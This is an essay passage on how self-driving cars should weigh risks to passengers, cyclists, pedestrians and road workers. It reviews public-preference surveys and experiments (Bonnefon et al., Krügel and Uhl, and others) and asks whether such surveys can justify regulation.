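Even separate figures for pedestrians can hide a transfer of risk to a smaller group, such as road workers. If Waymo's cars enter closed lanes more often than human drivers do, those workers may be in more danger than before, while pedestrians in general are far safer. There are too few road workers for injury statistics to show this quickly. A regulator would have to count how often cars enter closures, as California in effect did when it acted before anyone was hurt.

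## What the public prefers

Somebody has to decide how much each person's safety counts before a car can divide risk among road users. One suggestion is to ask the public, as Geisslinger did when he took his planner's weights from an online survey. Psychologists and economists have been asking people such questions since 2015, and the answers have changed as the situations described have become more like ordinary driving.

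### The social dilemma

The early surveys dealt with crashes in which someone was certain to die. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys of American participants. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Their median answer on how manufacturers should program cars was 85, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths). In another survey, only 23 per cent approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

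When participants imagined riding with a family member, they still rated the sacrifice as more moral than not. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. This is a social dilemma, like the prisoner's dilemma Anna and Ben faced when choosing between selfish and impartial cars.

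Participants also disliked the idea of a law that would bind everyone. Their average support for legally requiring the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, and their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car fell from 59 without such a law to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that the law could lead to deaths by delaying the switch to safer cars. For example, if self-driving cars prevented 1,000 deaths a year and the sacrifice rule prevented another ten, the rule would take a century to make up for the lives lost in a one-year delay it caused.

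The arithmetic is right, but the evidence that buyers would stay away is weak. It consists of ratings people gave in 2015, when hardly anyone had ridden in a self-driving car, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that these attitudes might not last. The ratings are also about buying a car, which robotaxi passengers don't do.

### From certain death to small risks

Later researchers added the uncertainty that these surveys left out. In *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) started from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. According to Krügel's doctoral thesis, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), 92 per cent of participants favoured diverting the trolley when the five were certain to die, and 49 per cent did when the five had an 80 per cent chance of escaping. At that point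 the expected number of deaths is one either way, so people who count expected deaths would be likely to split evenly.

Another version involved an empty self-driving car that had to endanger either one road worker or a group of five. The single worker's chance of an accident was always 1 per cent, while the group's ranged from 1 per cent down to 0.2 per cent, the point at which both options again have the same expected number of victims. The answers followed almost the same pattern as in the trolley cases.

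This similarity may mean that participants were close to risk neutral. Under Buchak's rule, someone with k = 2 counts a 20 per cent chance of five deaths as 1.8 deaths, and so diverts the trolley. In the road case, the same person counts the harm on both sides as roughly double, so the two sides stay equal. If most participants had been that cautious, more of them should have endangered the single person in the trolley case than in the road case. However, a reluctance to send a trolley towards someone who was safe could have hidden some caution.

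### Placing a car between two others

Krügel and Uhl (2024) studied ordinary driving. In December 2021 they showed 1,807 people in Germany a picture of a self-driving car between two other road users. The sample was representative by age (from 18 to 69), gender and federal state. Participants could move the car left or right in 99 steps to where they thought it should drive. The instructions explained that a collision was very unlikely but became likelier as the gap narrowed, and that it would kill everyone involved. The total chance of a collision was lowest in the middle and grew exponentially towards either side.

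Someone who cared only about avoiding collisions would leave the self-driving car in the middle. On average, participants did this only when each of the other cars held one person. Otherwise they gave more room to the fuller car. In the researchers' regression, raising the number of people in that car from one to five moved the self-driving car about 9 steps further away from it when the self-driving car was empty, and about 6 steps when participants imagined riding in it. The difference between 9 and 6 could be due to chance.

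It is also close to what impartiality would require. Suppose the chance of hitting a car halves with every ten steps of extra distance, and let s be the number of steps from the middle towards the car with one person in it. The expected number of deaths is then proportional to

empty car: 5 × 2^(−s/10) + 1 × 2^(s/10), which is lowest at s = 11.6

car with a passenger: 6 × 2^(−s/10) + 2 × 2^(s/10), which is lowest at s = 7.9

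The passenger would die in either collision, so the choice is between six deaths and two instead of five and one. The halving distance is invented, but for any value an impartial passenger should move the car about two thirds as far as they would move an empty one. A selfish passenger would leave it in the middle. Krügel and Uhl also compared situations with equal numbers of potential victims once the passenger is counted, such as two people against one with a passenger and three against two without, and again found no significant difference. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out that people mildly favor themselves.

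To check whether participants had realised that leaving the middle put them in more danger, the researchers invited 108 of them back and showed them a self-driving car, with themselves inside, between a car with five people and a car with one. They asked 51 to put the car where their own risk was lowest, and the average position was 49.5, almost exactly the middle. The other 57 chose between two pictures, and 50 picked the right one. In a final question without pictures, 99 of the 108 answered correctly.

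Participants seem to have understood that they were accepting extra risk for other people's sake. Krügel and Uhl infer that the social dilemma may be milder when risks are small. This goes a little too far, because the dilemma was a gap between what people thought cars should do and what they would buy, and the slider measured only their views on what cars should do. Participants in Bonnefon and colleagues' earlier study also said that a car should sacrifice them.

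There is other evidence that many people will accept a small risk for others but not a probable injury. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) describes an experiment in which 94 people programmed a car to hit either a wall, endangering the driver, or five pedestrians. The chance of serious injury was the same for the driver and the pedestrians, and ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. Fewer people chose the wall as the risk rose, even though that choice always meant fewer expected injuries. This pattern fits both the German results and the earlier reluctance to buy a car that might kill its owner.

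In some of the German pictures, a cyclist replaced a car with one occupant. Participants gave the cyclist slightly more room, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.088). Every collision was fatal, so the cyclist's greater vulnerability cannot explain any difference. On Fletcher's or Kauppinen's view, the cyclist should still get extra room because cyclists create little danger for others, but the public apparently attaches little importance to this.

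In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) report a much larger experiment, with almost 11,000 participants in eight countries. In every country, the vast majority weighed the severity of accidents as well as their probability, and national averages hardly differed. Everywhere, the social dilemma disappeared and cyclists got no more protection than their vulnerability would explain. Krügel and Uhl conclude that countries could agree more easily on everyday risks than on whom a car should hit in a crash.

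The slider mainly measures how much people count others and how much the number of victims matters to them, rather than their risk tolerance. As with the road workers, k makes no difference to the comparison, so a cautious person and a bold one who count lives in the same way would put the German car in the same place. Participants could also only trade one person's safety against another's. Nobody had to say how long a car should wait behind a cyclist, so a designer cannot use the results to decide whether 40 seconds or 13.5 minutes is too long.

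### Choosing risks for someone else

Experiments on choices made for other people come closer to measuring risk tolerance. Researchers compare the risks people take for themselves with those they take for a friend, client or stranger, and express the difference in standard deviations. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants. A positive number in the table means people took more risk for others than for themselves.

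| Kind of choice | Difference | Choices for others |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.009 | about the same |
| Relationships | 0.554 | bolder |
| Medicine | −0.267 | more cautious |
| Money | 0.010 | about the same |
| Money, losses only | −0.264 | more cautious |

The overall figure is close to zero partly because opposite effects cancel out. The difference in medical decisions is small. If one person chooses a treatment for themselves and another chooses for somebody else, the second will be more cautious about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021) quotes the abstract of another meta-analysis, by Pavel Atanasov, which found a similar pattern. People were more cautious for others by 0.33 standard deviations when losses were possible, but no more cautious when they could only gain.

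Polman and Wu (2020), in *Decision making for others involving risk*, found an average difference of only 0.10 between the risks people take for themselves and for others. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, reports that Polman and Wu found differences of 0.66 to 0.78, in the opposite direction, in studies of imagined high-stakes decisions. Mayiwar tested such decisions on 1,337 people working in Norway, including financial advisers and hospital managers. They chose between a safe and a risky option, either for themselves or for a client or colleague, in situations such as pension choices and layoffs. There was no consistent difference. The experiments were large enough that they would probably have detected a difference of 0.4, so the very large effects look doubtful, but they could easily have missed a difference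 of 0.1.

Physical danger may be a special case. In *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* (Stone, Choi and colleagues, 2013), 270 students considered dilemmas about safety and about romance. Some chose for themselves, some chose for a friend, and some predicted what the friend would choose. In the safety dilemmas, students chose more cautiously for the friend than for themselves, yet they expected the friend to take about as much risk as they would. In the romantic dilemmas, they took more risk for the friend than for themselves. Stone and colleagues explain both results by supposing that people who choose for others do what society approves of, which is to avoid risking injury but take risks in romance.

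This evidence gives some support to Buchak's cautious default as a description of how people treat each other's safety. But the students departed from her principle by choosing more cautiously than they expected the friend to. Under the principle, they should have deferred to what they knew of the friend's attitude. The evidence also doesn't directly concern the passenger behind the cyclist. In these experiments, the other person usually stands to gain as well as lose, and the chooser has little at stake, whereas the passenger saves time and the cyclist bears the risk. People may be much less careful when they have something to lose by being cautious.

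### Can a survey stand in for agreement?

If further studies confirmed that people everywhere want cars to weigh the number of potential victims, a regulator might claim a mandate to require it. Krügel and Uhl offer an argument for this based on a contract theory of ethics, which holds that imposing a risk is justified only if the people affected have agreed that it is acceptable. They suggest that a car trained on the judgements of a representative sample could put an "aggregate consensus" into practice. They add that people's own interests distort these judgements less because people make them before they are in any particular situation. The car can then apply a principle that its driver endorsed at home but may abandon when in a hurry.

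The point about timing is good, but it would be stronger if people did not know whether they were more often car occupants or bystanders. In the German sample, 93 per cent had a driving licence and 78 per cent drove at least twice a week, so most could expect to be in a car more often than on a bicycle beside one.

A more serious problem is that averaging people's answers doesn't mean they agree. The fit of Krügel and Uhl's regression implies that individual answers typically differed from the predicted average by about 19 steps, twice the 9-step shift in the car's position when four people were added. Some of this variation was imprecision, since the follow-up participants' answers had a standard deviation of about 12 steps even when they had to find the safest position for themselves. But considerable disagreement remains, and someone who wanted the car 20 steps further from the cyclist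 has not agreed to the average position. Geisslinger made a similar point about averaging the weights for his planner.

It is also unclear which preference would give regulators a mandate. Participants in Bonnefon and colleagues' study thought that self-driving cars should minimise deaths, but they did not want to buy one that did and opposed a law requiring it. A regulator could cite their moral views as a mandate for the law, or their opposition as a mandate not to pass it.

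Preferences also depend on what people think others chose. In another experiment, de Melo and colleagues told some of their 200 participants that between 55 and 85 per cent of earlier participants had chosen the wall, depending on the risk to the pedestrians, and told the rest that only 5 to 35 per cent had. The first group chose the wall more often. De Melo and colleagues note that media campaigns could have a similar effect. If regulators based their rules on polls, a carmaker with a large advertising budget could influence the rules for its own cars.

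Mistaken beliefs can also affect the answers. In *Perceptions of safety, fairness and risk in road spaces*, Fox, Timmons and Lunn (2026) cite London bus stops where a cycle lane runs between the stop and the pavement. Cyclists and pedestrians rarely collide there, but many older and disabled people consider the stops unsafe. Their fear deserves attention even if they overestimate the danger, since it may keep them at home. Better crossings might ease that fear, whereas a car that acted on an exaggerated estimate of the danger could shift risk onto someone else.

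People also expect much more of machines than of human drivers. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which matching human safety was far from enough to make self-driving cars acceptable. Most people rate themselves as better than average drivers, so they aren't impressed by a car that is only safer than average. If the public would accept only cars that were five times as safe as human drivers, a regulator who followed this preference would ban cars that were twice as safe, even though they could halve the rate of injury.

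### Hypothetical answers and missing people

The German participants took a median of four and a half minutes to complete the survey, and nobody's safety depended on the result. Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating it with participants who lose money whenever "their" car has a collision. This would help, since Holt and Laury found people more cautious when they played for real money. But Batteux and colleagues found that real stakes made no difference to the gap between people's choices for themselves and for others. Researchers could also put people in a simulated car, which may make their answers a better guide for engineers, according to *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*. However, losing a few euros or hitting a virtual pedestrian is very different from risking a real injury.

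Better incentives would not reach the people the surveys miss. The German sample included nobody under 18 or over 69, although children and old people use the roads too. Fox and colleagues surveyed 1,600 people in Ireland and recruited 100 of them through disability organisations, but some disabled people still could not use the online form. Of the respondents, 833 drove but never cycled, and only 47 cycled but never drove. If those 47 all wanted a car to leave cyclists 20 more steps of room than everyone else, they would raise the average by only 0.6 of a step.

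People who cycle but never drive are endangered by passing cars but never save time by passing cyclists themselves, so their answers deserve more weight than their numbers alone would give them. A researcher could recruit many more of them and report their views separately. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises a 2021 study that used smaller discussions, in which drivers, pedestrians and disabled road users disagreed about the principles that should govern self-driving cars. Pedestrians stressed equity and wanted the cars to be part of public transport.

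### What a majority may impose

Even a perfect survey of road users would not settle what they may do to one another. The Moral Machine experiment, which Krügel describes in the thesis, collected almost 40 million judgements about unavoidable crashes from volunteers around the world. One of the strongest preferences was to save younger people before older ones. Official ethics committees nevertheless recommend that cars ignore age, and the Munich planner does. If popularity were enough, engineers would have to reprogram the planner to favour younger people. Krügel also reports the objections that surveys can uncover bad preferences, such as racist ones, and that they collect opinions without the arguments for them.

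The same problem applies to the cyclist case. Suppose 90 per cent of the public wanted cars to pass the cyclist whenever doing so saved 40 seconds. The expected harm to the cyclist would still be $3, and the passenger's gain $0.22. Most of that majority would be voting to save themselves time at someone else's risk, and the cyclist could reasonably ask why a rule should be fair just because many people benefit from it.

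Democracies impose risks on outvoted minorities whenever they set a speed limit or license a factory, but their authority to do so comes from a procedure in which the minority can argue, vote, go to court and try to change the law later. Krügel and Uhl also suggest a popular vote, which would be closer to such a procedure than a survey is. It would still need protection for people who are always on the losing side.

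Public preferences have a better claim to decide matters that ethics and law leave open. If careful argument showed only that a car should count five potential victims between three and five times as much as one, a survey would be a fair way to choose a figure within that range but a poor way to choose one outside it. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes "hybrid" methods that combine lay intuitions with expert judgement. These methods could work this way if the experts set the range and had to defend it in public. Regulators can also learn from surveys that people will refuse to use cars that follow a particular rule. That is a good reason to explain the rule better or introduce it gradually, but it does not show that the people the rule protects should accept more risk.
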